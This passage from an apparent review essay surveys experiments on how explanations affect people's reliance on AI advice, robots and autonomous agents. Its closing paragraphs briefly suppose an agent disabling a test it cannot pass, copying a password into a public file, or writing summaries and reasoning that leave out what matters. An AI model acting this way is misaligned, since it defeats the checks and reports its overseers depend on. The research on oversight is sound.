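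The person has become worse at telling good advice from bad. Without explanations, they switched in 60 per cent of the cases where switching was right and 30 per cent of those where it was wrong, a gap of 30 percentage points. With explanations, they switched in 90 and 70 per cent, a gap of 20 points. Accuracy still rises because the system is right in two thirds of these disagreements, so switching more often usually helps. A person who always switched would get 80 right without reading any explanations.

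Changing the mix of cases reverses the result. If the system alone were right in 10 cases and the person alone in 20, the same rates of switching and resisting would give 80 right answers without explanations and 75 with them. An experimenter who reports only accuracy could therefore find that explanations help or harm depending on how good the system is, even though their effect on people's judgement is the same.

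The severity of different mistakes matters too. In the original example, explanations produce six more good switches and four more bad ones. This is worthwhile only if the harm from a bad switch is less than one and a half times the benefit of a good one, which is unlikely when a bad switch could lose the convoy.

Researchers often report cruder measures. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, eight counted how often people agreed with the system and eight how often they switched to its answer. Neither count shows whether the advice was right. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, a measure with the weakness just described.

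Two experiments come close to the invented example. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares explanations that show examples with explanations that show which features mattered. People who saw examples switched to right advice more often than people who saw only features. But they were worse at resisting wrong advice than people who saw no explanation, by somewhere between 1.0 and 24.6 per cent, so the harm could be trivial or severe.

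*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a smaller and apparently less harmful effect. Explanations in words raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the system combined its advice into one recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it broke the advice down. People overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper cautions against taking the gain as evidence that people got better at telling right advice from wrong, because the effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice.

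### What happens across many experiments

A single experiment may depend on an unusual task, so researchers have also pooled results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It put them on one scale, Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by how much scores vary between people.

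People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should put less effort into explanations and more into dividing the work between people and AI.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with one set of experiments that used the same interface for several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. At classifying birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and the two together 90 per cent. Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. If so, a supervisor who delegates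 because the vehicle is the better navigator would, for the same reason, find its mistakes hard to spot.

Two years later, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, such as language models. They built AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the results, collecting 1,955 results from 420 papers. Overall, as in the earlier analysis, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35).

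This time explanations were associated with a larger improvement over people working alone (p = 0.002). This is the most encouraging pooled result for explanations, but it does not show that they help people catch errors. In the 100-decision example, the person alone gets 70 right, so explanations increase the benefit of advice from 9 points to 11, but they also more than double the number of AI errors the person accepts. The same could have happened in the real experiments, because the AI alone was significantly better than people on decision tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues also treat this part of their analysis as exploratory. Experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways, and the researchers tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests.

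Raees and Papangelis chose 22 studies that each directly measured appropriate, excessive or insufficient reliance, so their review is closer to the supervisor's problem. They class the interventions' effect on appropriate reliance as positive in seven studies, negative in five and absent or unclear in six. Not all of these interventions were explanations. The review lists explanations through examples or features among the methods that had no effect, and lists making people think first, offering a second opinion and presenting explanations as deductive arguments among those that helped. The tally counts small and large studies equally, so it is a better guide to what to test than to how well anything works.

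### When the person is as good as the system

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier experiments in which explanations helped had used systems much more accurate than their users. Explanations improved people's decisions by moving them closer to the system's, but letting the system decide alone would have worked better. In one of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment-price tests, for example, people alone were off by $331,000 on average, people using the model by $232,000, and the model alone by $200,000.

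Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the system was about as accurate as people, so that participants would improve a lot if they could recognise its mistakes but not if they followed it blindly. The 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from an American law school admission test. Everyone who had the system's help saw its recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was either highlighting of the most influential words in a review or a short written argument for a logic question.

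On every task, people working with the system did better than either people or the system alone. Explanations did not significantly increase this advantage. They tended to raise accuracy when the system was right and lower it when the system was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

A pilot test with beer reviews suggests how this happens. A review might open with praise and end with a complaint. If the system judged it positive and highlighted only the words that supported this judgement, a reader could stop after the first sentence and miss the complaint. The highlighting could accurately show which words led to the output and still omit the evidence that the output was wrong. The extra reliance was less pronounced when the system also highlighted words that pointed the other way, in a different colour.

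Bansal and colleagues then tried showing both sides only when the system's confidence was low. This seemed to shift people's agreement with the system in the right direction but did not significantly improve their final accuracy.

### Making people think first

People accept bad recommendations that come with explanations partly because they don't study the explanations. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) suggests that people rarely analyse each recommendation and instead form a general impression of the system's competence, which the mere presence of explanations can improve.

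To test ways of interrupting this habit, Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 people photographs of meals. The task was to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a substitute with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested substitutes, with an estimate of how much each would reduce the carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. One group had no AI, and two saw the suggestions and explanations immediately. Each of the other three groups had to do something before seeing them:

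- click a button to request the suggestion
- choose an answer of their own, which they could then change
- wait 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image

These three designs, called cognitive forcing functions, significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing explanations immediately. But people still accepted some wrong suggestions where they would have chosen better without help.

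People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, finding them harder to use and trusting them less. A company that chose between these designs by surveying its customers would therefore tend to pick one that let more errors through. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more on average than people who don't.

### Explanations that make checking cheap

Another account of overreliance treats it as a sensible economy. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking a recommendation against what they gain by catching a mistake. In a simple version of this idea, let q be the chance that the advice is wrong, L the loss from accepting wrong advice, and c the cost of a check that always finds the mistake. Checking pays when

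q × L > c

If a system is wrong one time in ten and a mistake costs $20, checking its answer is worth at most $2 of effort. A participant in an online experiment who earns the same whatever they answer loses almost nothing by being wrong, so even a ten-second check may not be worth it. An explanation can change the decision to check by reducing the effort of checking, but many explanations increase it, because the person has to understand the explanation as well as the question.

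Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this by asking people to solve mazes with a simulated AI that recommended an exit. Across five studies with 731 people, overreliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow, and how much money was at stake. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze. A highlighted path does this well because a person can trace it to see whether it crosses a wall. Many other experiments may have found no benefit because their explanations didn't save people any work.

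*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) goes further, arguing that an explanation is useful for deciding whether to accept advice only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Describing how the system reached the answer is not enough. For example, highlighted words in a beer review show what influenced the system, but the reader still has to read the whole review to know whether it is positive. Fok and Weld add that most tasks do not allow easy verification, however good the explanation is.

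The convoy supervisor faces both kinds of task. If the vehicle rejects a road because a bridge is down and displays a current photograph of the bridge, the supervisor can quickly confirm the reason. If it chooses a road because the pursuer is probably elsewhere, the supervisor can't tell where the pursuer is from a list of the sensors that influenced this estimate. By Fok and Weld's reasoning, an explanation should help the supervisor judge the first decision much more than the second.

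Their theory is about single decisions, but an explanation that doesn't help the supervisor verify the current advice may still reveal a specific weakness, such as the camera network's reliance on headlights. To benefit later, the supervisor would have to remember that weakness at the right moment.

### Fluent explanations from language models

Language models usually explain their answers without being asked, and the explanations read well whether or not the answers are right. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such explanations in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, a pre-registered experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight two-choice factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional model whose responses the researchers had prepared using responses from real models. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some responses gave only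 an answer, and others added an explanation, three links to sources, or both.

| Theta's response | People's accuracy when Theta was right | People's accuracy when Theta was wrong | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to give Theta's answer, and more confident, whether that answer was right or wrong. People also rated on a seven-point scale how well each response justified its answer, and explanations without sources scored 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Readers evidently could not tell sound explanations from unsound ones by how convincing they seemed.

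Sources worked better, increasing agreement with right answers and reducing it with wrong ones. But the links were real and mostly accurate, and Kim and colleagues warn that fake or irrelevant ones could make a bad answer look more trustworthy.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37.0 per cent of the time if they clicked and 24.2 per cent of the time if links were available but they didn't click. Even after clicking, they repeated Theta's mistake 63 per cent of the time. The links may explain only part of the difference in accuracy, because careful people may be both more likely to click and more likely to answer correctly.

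The best choice of format depends on how often the model is right. If Theta were right 90 per cent of the time and people behaved as they did in the experiment, their accuracy would be 69.2 per cent with sources alone and 74.2 per cent with sources and explanations. Adding explanations would raise accuracy by five points but make people worse at resisting wrong answers, the same trade-off as in the 100-decision example. As models improve, designers who look only at average accuracy will have more reason to add persuasive explanations, and users will be less prepared for the remaining errors.

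Some explanations do reveal errors. One question was whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Theta's answer was yes, but its explanation put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which means that just under half live in Brazil. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this. People were right 30.3 per cent of the time when they saw one of these, compared with 16.7 per cent when a wrong answer came with a consistent explanation. This result is based on only three questions, which may have been easier than the others. It still fits Fok and Weld's argument, because anyone can check the answer by doing the division, without outside knowledge.

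### Evidence beside the explanation

If users don't open links, designers can put the evidence on the same screen. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) did this in *Show me the evidence*, an experiment on fact-checking. A language model judged whether claims were true, and 208 people decided for each of eight claims whether to use its verdict or do more research. They could click to open two documents shown next to the verdict. For the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build, one document explained that the claim misrepresented its source. The source had said this only about badly placed windmills, and had added that a windmill on a good site could generate that much energy within three years.

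All participants saw the model's verdict and a number showing how certain it was. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, a second group read an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and a third group got no explanation.

People used correct verdicts 73 per cent of the time and incorrect ones 36 per cent of the time. The type of explanation made no significant difference to either figure. Participants named the evidence as a basis for 68 per cent of their decisions, more than any other source of information, and 64 per cent of participants opened both documents for every claim. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people clicked on a source for only about a quarter of the responses that included sources.

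Explanations seem to have partly replaced reading the documents. Among participants without explanations, 83 per cent opened every document, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the two groups with explanations. Opening fewer documents did not measurably harm those groups' decisions. Some participants wrote that comparing an explanation with the documents helped them spot mistakes in the model's reasoning, which they could not have done with the explanation alone.

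The experiment does not prove that the evidence caused people's success, because every group had it. People could also reject a verdict without committing to the opposite one, which made caution easier than it would be in a real newsroom, where more research takes time. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) is a doctoral thesis that includes the same experiment as a chapter, so it does not count as a second, independent result.

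Warren and colleagues also report that, across all participants, people who said they trusted the system more used its verdicts more often (r = 0.425) and relied less on the evidence (r = −0.29). But they report negative correlations between trust and use of the verdicts within each of the three groups. The groups did not differ noticeably in trust or in how often they used the verdicts, so these figures can hardly all be right. The positive correlation deserves little weight until someone resolves the conflict.

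### Timing explanations to the user's trust

Explanations that push people towards agreement could still be useful for people who agree too little. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this idea on members of the public answering science questions and on doctors making diagnoses from written symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI. They gave their own answer, saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, made a final decision, learned the correct answer, and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

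In this setting, stated trust did predict behaviour. The higher people's latest trust rating, the more often they switched to the AI's answer on the next problem. When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8 per cent when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 per cent of its right diagnoses, compared with 40 per cent otherwise. Trust ratings may have predicted behaviour better here than in Dzindolet and colleagues' research because people gave them immediately before the decision and about one specific task.

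Srinivasan and Thomason then had the AI respond to these ratings. When trust was 4 or lower, it added a few sentences supporting its recommendation. This reduced underreliance at those moments by 13 to 31 per cent and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 10 to 19 per cent. When trust was above 8, the AI gave reasons why its recommendation might be wrong, such as another illness that would fit the symptoms. This reduced overreliance at those moments by 10 to 23 per cent and improved accuracy by 8 to 20 per cent.

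Srinivasan and Thomason added the rate of rejecting right advice to the rate of accepting wrong advice. The total fell with both kinds of explanation, so people were not just agreeing more or less often. On the science questions, which had two options each, a lower total means a wider gap between switching to right advice and switching to wrong advice. This is the same measure that fell from 30 points to 20 in the 100-decision example.

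Always showing supporting explanations did not bring the same benefits and made the doctors' diagnoses less accurate. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who see an explanation for every recommendation see many misleading explanations and stop believing them. The timing of pauses also mattered. Making people wait ten seconds before a final decision helped when their trust was high, in line with Buçinca and colleagues' results. A message that the AI was thinking did not help people whose trust was low.

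The groups were small, with 30 people in each for the science questions and 20 doctors in each for the diagnoses, so the exact percentages are uncertain. A practical version would also need a measure of how much the user trusts the system at each moment. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer this from how people interacted with the AI, but none of their methods reliably identified moments of high or low trust. The alternative is to ask the user after every decision, which a supervisor in the middle of a mission might not tolerate.

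Participants also learned the correct answer after each problem, so they could adjust their trust to the AI's record. But a supervisor who rejects a vehicle's route rarely finds out whether it would have been safe. The supervisor's trust could stay low for good reasons or for reasons unrelated to the vehicle, and an AI that responds to every low rating by giving arguments for its recommendation would treat both cases alike.

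## What must be explained when a system acts instead of advising?

A system that acts carries on until someone stops it, whereas a recommendation takes effect only if someone accepts it. A supervisor who is distracted or undecided therefore in effect approves the system's next move. Experiments on single recommendations thus cover only part of what the supervisor needs to know.

Actions come in sequences, so small error rates compound. If the convoy vehicle chose correctly at 99 per cent of junctions and its errors were independent, it would get through 100 junctions without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). A turn may also make sense only as part of a longer plan. For example, the vehicle might take a detour to locate the pursuer so that it can later dash safely for the exit. A list of the sensor readings behind the turn would not fully explain it, because the list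 would omit this plan.

Each action also changes the situation. When the vehicle turns onto a road without sensors, it has less information for its next decision. Nobody sees what would have happened on the other road, so the supervisor, unlike an experimenter, cannot check the choice against a correct answer.

There may be little time to read an explanation. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 42 metres while someone reads a message for three seconds. Some mistakes are also permanent. A supervisor can reject a route before departure, but rejecting it is useless once the pursuer has caught the convoy.

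### Delegation and its limits

Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, argues that automation cannot save people any mental work if they have to follow everything it does and why. If the user delegates to the system as a supervisor does to a subordinate, the terms of the delegation should determine what the system communicates, which leaves out most of its inner workings. Israelsen and Ahmed call these terms an "intent frame" of goals, plans, constraints and values.

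Suppose the supervisor tells the vehicle to reach the exit within 40 minutes and avoid the bridge, and the agreed plan is for it to wait under cover until minute 15. The supervisor then needs an explanation if the vehicle is stationary at minute 20, but not at minute 10. The supervisor can ignore the vehicle while it follows the plan, and if it departs from the plan, its message can be short because the supervisor already knows the rest.

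This arrangement leaves failures unexplained. If the vehicle reports only that it can no longer meet the deadline, the supervisor can't tell whether a sensor has broken, the pursuer has blocked the road, or the planner has misjudged the distances. The supervisor should repair a broken sensor, accept the delay if the road is blocked, and stop using a bad planner. The stated intent may also be incomplete. A vehicle could follow every instruction and still drive through a crowded market that nobody thought to rule out.

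Miller's argument is therefore a better guide to what a supervisor should see during a mission than to what the system should record. A supervisor with ten seconds to deal with one vehicle has no use for the planner's calculations, but the system should still record them because an engineer needs them to decide whether the same failure will happen again.

### Three levels of transparency

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, offer a more detailed scheme, which they developed at the US Army Research Laboratory. It divides what an operator might see into three levels:

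1. what the system is doing, and its goals and proposed actions
2. its reasoning, including the constraints it considers
3. what it expects to happen, including the chance of failure and the uncertainty in that forecast

For the convoy, level 1 might be "turning left to reach the north exit", level 2 "the bridge road has no working sensors", and level 3 "arrival in 12 minutes, with a 10 per cent risk of interception". Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, which agrees with Miller about leaving out the reasoning.

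They do not expect transparency to always increase trust. If the extra information shows that a system is unreliable, people should trust it less. They also expect transparency to give operators more to read and process, although the system can save them some work by calculating likely outcomes.

*Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018), a later review by several of the model's developers, judges the model effective for calibrating trust. Experiments by other researchers have had more mixed results. In several of them, a program called the Recommender proposes one of two uninhabited vehicles for a mission, and the participant accepts it or chooses the other. The right choice depends on each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery, on how much each of these matters for the mission, and on conditions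 such as rain.

The low-transparency display shows how much importance the program gives to each factor. The high-transparency display adds the scores the program calculated and the conditions it took into account. If the Recommender fails to account for rain on a vehicle's path, the rain symbol appears on the map but not in the graph of scores. A participant can find the error by comparing the two, so this is a good example of an explanation that helps people check advice.

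In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students used a Recommender that was right 75 per cent of the time. A more transparent display made their decisions faster and more accurate, and they rated the work as less demanding. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) found that a similar display sped up decisions without making them more accurate, but their combined experiments to date still showed a gain in accuracy.

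But people may gain more from accepting right proposals than from rejecting wrong ones. Tatasciore and colleagues report this result from two of their earlier experiments. They also describe an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which greater transparency made people worse at telling right proposals from wrong ones.

The system's reliability seems to matter too. In an experiment by Gegoff and colleagues (*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*), participants knew in advance how reliable the program would be. The fuller display helped them reject wrong proposals when reliability was low, but it did not correct their overreliance when reliability was high. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that participants did not examine the display closely enough when they expected the program to be right.

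Studies have mostly not found the extra work that Chen and colleagues expected. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of 17 experiments by Van de Merwe and colleagues, found a general trend towards better performance without a heavier mental workload when people responded to a system's proposals or supervised it. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, likewise found effects of transparency on task performance but none on mental workload in autonomous collision avoidance.

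Each mission in the Recommender experiments ends once the participant has chosen a vehicle. Participants never have to notice that the vehicle has gone wrong on the way, so the experiments are better evidence about approving a plan than about supervising its execution.

### Turning a plan into sentences

A planning program can produce such information automatically. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, built a simulated scouting robot that plans with a POMDP, the kind of model that the convoy vehicle could use. The robot checks buildings for danger before a human teammate goes in. Each part of its model fills the gaps in a sentence that the designers wrote in advance:

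| Part of the model | Information in the sentence |
| --- | --- |
| Chosen action | The robot considers the doctor's office safe |
| Belief about hidden facts | It is 67 per cent confident |
| Effects of actions | Entering without protective gear carries a 33 per cent risk of injury |
| Observation | A sensor has detected traces of chemicals |
| Sensor accuracy | The camera misses gunmen 30 per cent of the time |
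| Reward | Going in unprotected is dangerous, and gear causes a small delay |

To calculate the risk of injury, the robot averages over the situations it considers possible:

P(injury) = Σ b(s) × P(injury | s, no gear)

Here b(s) is the probability that the robot assigns to situation s. If it assigns a 30 per cent probability to gunmen being inside, and gunmen would injure an unprotected person 90 per cent of the time, the risk is 0.3 × 0.9 = 27 per cent, assuming there is no other danger.

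These sentences contain the numbers that the robot uses to choose its action, so they are faithful, whereas a language model's written reasoning may not be. They can still mislead if the numbers are wrong. If dust has covered the camera since the designers measured its accuracy, the robot will both plan with the old accuracy figure and report it.

### The scouting-robot experiment

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, tested some of these sentences on people recruited online. Each participant worked with one of six versions of the robot and searched eight buildings in each of three missions. The robot scanned a building with a chemical sensor, a camera and a microphone, then declared it safe or dangerous. The participant decided whether to wear protective gear, which took about 30 seconds each to put on and take off. Entering a dangerous building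 without the gear was fatal, and the team then had to search the whole town again.

Three versions had high ability and were always right. The other three had a faulty camera that failed to detect gunmen, so they sometimes called a dangerous building safe. At each level of ability, one version gave only its verdict, one added its confidence as a percentage, and one added what each sensor had detected. The analysis covers 140 of the 160 people recruited.

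| Robot's ability | Explanation | Trust in its ability (1 to 7) | Followed the robot | Correct decisions | Missions completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | None | 4.31 | 74.2% | 71.9% | 52.2% |
| Low | Confidence | 6.15 | 84.6% | 91.9% | 97.1% |
| Low | Sensor reports | 6.07 | 81.5% | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| High | None | 6.39 | 93.4% | 93.4% | 77.4% |
| High | Confidence | 6.18 | 87.8% | 87.8% | 94.7% |
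| High | Sensor reports | 6.57 | 93.0% | 93.0% | 91.7% |

With the low-ability robot, both kinds of explanation significantly increased trust, correct decisions and completed missions. With the high-ability robot, explanations made no significant difference to any measure. Wang and colleagues suggest that people who never saw the robot fail had no reason to study its explanations. But the groups were small, between 18 and 31 people each, so the experiment could have missed a real benefit. Completed missions rose from 77.4 to over 90 per cent, which would matter if the rise was not due to chance.

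The averages also roughly indicate whether people became better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. The low-ability robot was wrong about 16.7 per cent of the time. If that rate held in every group, people without explanations followed about 78 per cent of its right verdicts and 57 per cent of its wrong ones. The figures are 96 and 28 per cent with confidence levels, and 91 and 34 per cent with sensor reports. The true error rate may have differed between groups because failed teams repeated buildings. Even so, the result is much better than in most of the advice experiments, where explanations tended to increase agreement with wrong answers as well.

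The robot's explanations got visibly worse when it was about to fail. When the camera missed a gunman but the microphone picked up hostile talk, the robot's confidence dropped and the sensor reports contradicted each other. A robot with only a camera would have reached the wrong conclusion with high confidence.

Wang and colleagues' companion paper, which uses much of the same data, includes a version of the explanation that left out the microphone and reported only the chemical sensor and the camera. People working with the faulty robot completed 43.0 per cent of missions, no better than those given no explanation. They could learn that the camera was unreliable but could not tell whether there were gunmen in the next building. Telling people that a system has a weakness is of little use unless they also learn when it matters or what to do about it.

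Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues report in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* that, in a vehicle-selection task, extra information improved people's decisions only when it came with a recommendation.

The companion paper also shows a possible bias, because incomplete entries occurred only in groups that received explanations. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of the two successful explanation groups for the low-ability robot, but the analysis included only 19 and 18. Perhaps the least patient people left. But even if every missing person had failed all three missions, the groups would have completed about 74 and 67 per cent of their missions, still well above 52.2 per cent.

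The trust scores are harder to interpret. When the robots gave confidence levels, people trusted the faulty robot (6.15) almost exactly as much as the perfect one (6.18). Without explanations, the scores were 4.31 for the faulty robot and 6.39 for the perfect one, which reflected their real abilities much better. Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted the faulty robot more because it was more useful once they could tell when to doubt it. That seems reasonable for this task, but someone who trusts the robot this much might later use it where its explanations don't expose its errors.

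People who saw confidence levels also reported understanding how the robot made its decisions, although a percentage does not show how a decision was made. They could not tell that the camera was at fault, so they could not have told anyone what to repair. The robot reported on buildings, and the participant decided how to enter them. The experiment therefore tests a sequence of decisions with serious consequences, but not whether people can stop a robot from making a dangerous move of its own.

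### Motion as an explanation

A robot's movements can show people what it is about to do faster than they could read an explanation. Dragan and Srinivasa call such movement legible, and Israelsen and Ahmed illustrate it with a robot setting a table. The robot might grip a plate from above with two hands before sliding it along the table, but from the side with one hand before removing it.

Dragan and Srinivasa score a movement by how early an observer could guess its goal:

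legibility = ∫ P(G | movement up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

P is the probability that an observer assigns to the true goal G, and the weight f(t) is larger early in the movement. Suppose a robot reaches for the left of two cups, and an observer guesses the goal at three moments, with weights 3, 2 and 1. If the hand goes straight there, the probabilities might be 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, which gives a score of 0.60. If it swings out to the left first, the movement takes longer but the goal is clear sooner, so the probabilities might be 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which gives a score of 0.82.

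Someone working beside the robot can use this information immediately, by moving an arm out of the way, but it does not help them judge whether the left cup is the correct one. Kwon and colleagues, whose work Israelsen and Ahmed also describe, extend the idea to failure. Their robots move in ways that show what they are trying to do and why they cannot do it, for example by straining at an object that is too heavy. This partly answers the objection to delegation, but only for failures that have a recognisable physical cause and that the robot can detect.

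Chadalavada and colleagues had a robot project its intended path onto the floor. People nearby can compare the line with what the robot then does, so each trip gives them evidence of how predictable it is. They can also spot some mistakes in advance. If the line runs through a box, the robot has probably not detected the box. But the projection shows only the next few metres, and a supervisor watching a convoy from another building would need to see the intended path on a map.

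### Explanations in a moving car

Drivers have even less time. The best-known early experiment is *Why did my car just do that?*, which Koo and colleagues published in 2015. They put 64 people in a driving simulator with a car that could brake by itself. Some heard a "how" message describing the action, such as "The car is braking". Others heard a "why" message giving the reason, such as "Obstacle ahead", and others heard both. (These terms differ from Wang and Benbasat's, in which a "how" explanation sets out a shopping adviser's reasoning.)

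People who heard only "how" messages drove poorly. Drivers preferred "why" messages and drove better with them. Hearing both produced the safest driving but also more negative feelings. "Why" messages probably helped more because drivers can already feel the car braking, whereas "obstacle ahead" directs their attention to something they can check through the windscreen and may have to steer around.

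Passengers in a driverless car cannot steer, so recent studies focus more on comfort and willingness to take control. In *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024), Omeiza and colleagues gave 39 people simulated rides with either vague or specific explanations. Specific explanations made passengers feel safer when the car's perception system made few errors, but more anxious when it made many and the explanations revealed them. The errors justified this anxiety, but a manufacturer that wanted calm passengers would have a reason to keep the explanations vague.

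Kaufman and colleagues examined wrong explanations in *What Did My Car Say?*, also from 2024. They showed 232 people simulated drives in which the car drove identically and only the accuracy of its explanations varied. Errors reduced people's comfort in relying on the car, their satisfaction with the explanations, and even their ratings of its driving. The effect was stronger when the errors were more serious or the situation could have caused more harm.

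Whether these people judged the car unfairly depends on where the explanation came from. If the car reports a cyclist where there is a parked van, and the report comes from the perception system that also steers the car, passengers have good reason to worry. If a separate program generated the report from the video, the error may have nothing to do with the steering. Passengers cannot tell from the report alone which system produced it. The results also suggest that a car that drives well could lose deserved trust because of a poor explanation program.

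### Showing how a policy behaves

Many robots and game-playing programs learn their policies by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which actions that lead to rewards become more likely. No designer has written down the reasons for their actions. Researchers have often looked for those reasons with heat maps of the screen.

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey and colleagues, 2020) tested conclusions that people had drawn from such heat maps. In the video game Breakout, a player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, and can score quickly by opening a tunnel through the wall and sending the ball behind it. Heat maps of a trained program had highlighted the area around the tunnel, which suggested that the program had learned to aim there. If so, the highlighting should follow the tunnel when it moves. When Atrey and colleagues moved the tunnel, the highlighting did not reliably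 follow. They recommend using heat maps to form hypotheses about a program, then testing each one by changing the game.

A heat map also explains one moment, whereas a supervisor needs to know how the policy behaves over time. In 2018 Amir and Amir proposed a method called HIGHLIGHTS that chooses short clips of a program's most important decisions. It measures the importance of a situation by how much the choice of action matters there:

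I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), taken over all actions a

Q(s, a) is the program's estimate of the total future reward after taking action a in situation s. If the convoy vehicle's estimate is 90 points for the best turn at a junction and −1,000 for the worst, the importance is 1,090. On an empty road where every option is worth between 85 and 88 points, it is 3. A supervisor with five minutes before departure would see the junction but not the empty road.

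In 2021, Huber and colleagues combined clips of important situations with heat maps to explain programs that played Pac-Man. People understood the programs significantly better after watching important situations than after watching randomly chosen ones. Adding heat maps made no significant difference in most cases, although there were signs that they helped people see what information the programs used.

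Clips of important situations are thus the better-supported method, but they can omit dangers the program has not learned about, because it calculates importance from its own reward estimates. If the convoy vehicle has never learned that a certain road floods, it will estimate similar rewards for every option there, and the clip in which it drives into the water will not be selected. An engineer can reduce this risk by adding situations that people consider dangerous, whatever the program's estimates.

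### Reviewing a software agent's plan

Software agents built on language models can show their plans in ordinary language. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using such an agent for six everyday tasks of varying risk, such as booking flights and paying by credit card. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation. The study varied how much users took part in each stage.

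The arrangement worked well when the plan was good and users took part in the execution where necessary. But people readily trusted plans that only looked plausible. A plan to "find the cheapest flight, enter the passenger's details and pay" looks plausible even if the agent will later pick the wrong date. The user can see that mistake only when the agent fills in the form, so a user who has approved the plan still needs to check the payment.

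People do not always look at details when they need them most. In one part of Tatasciore and colleagues' 2025 experiment, participants could choose a fuller display for each mission. They chose it for 41 per cent of missions, and more often when a mission seemed difficult. The level of risk did not affect how often they chose it, even though mistakes on high-risk missions cost them more of their bonus. Having the choice did not improve their accuracy either. If users of software agents behave similarly, they will check the details of a complicated but harmless step more often than those of a simple step that deletes their files.

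Longer tasks make this harder. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. When a model attempts a task as long as its time horizon, a user who knows nothing else about the run has roughly even odds that it succeeded.

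A system that acts may leave a record too long for a user to read in full. If an agent takes 2,000 actions and a user spends ten seconds on each, the review takes more than five and a half hours. Reading a random 100 of them takes 17 minutes, but if five of the 2,000 were harmful, the sample has about a 23 per cent chance of including any of those five. The agent can write a summary, but the summary, like the agent's written reasoning, may leave out what matters.

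For tasks like METR's, users can often check the result instead of reading most of the record. If the job was to make a program run faster without changing its output, they can time it and compare the outputs. This kind of easy verification worked in the maze experiments, and it requires no account of how the agent did the work. However, it misses anything the agent did that does not show in the result, such as copying a password into a public file or switching off a test that it could not pass.

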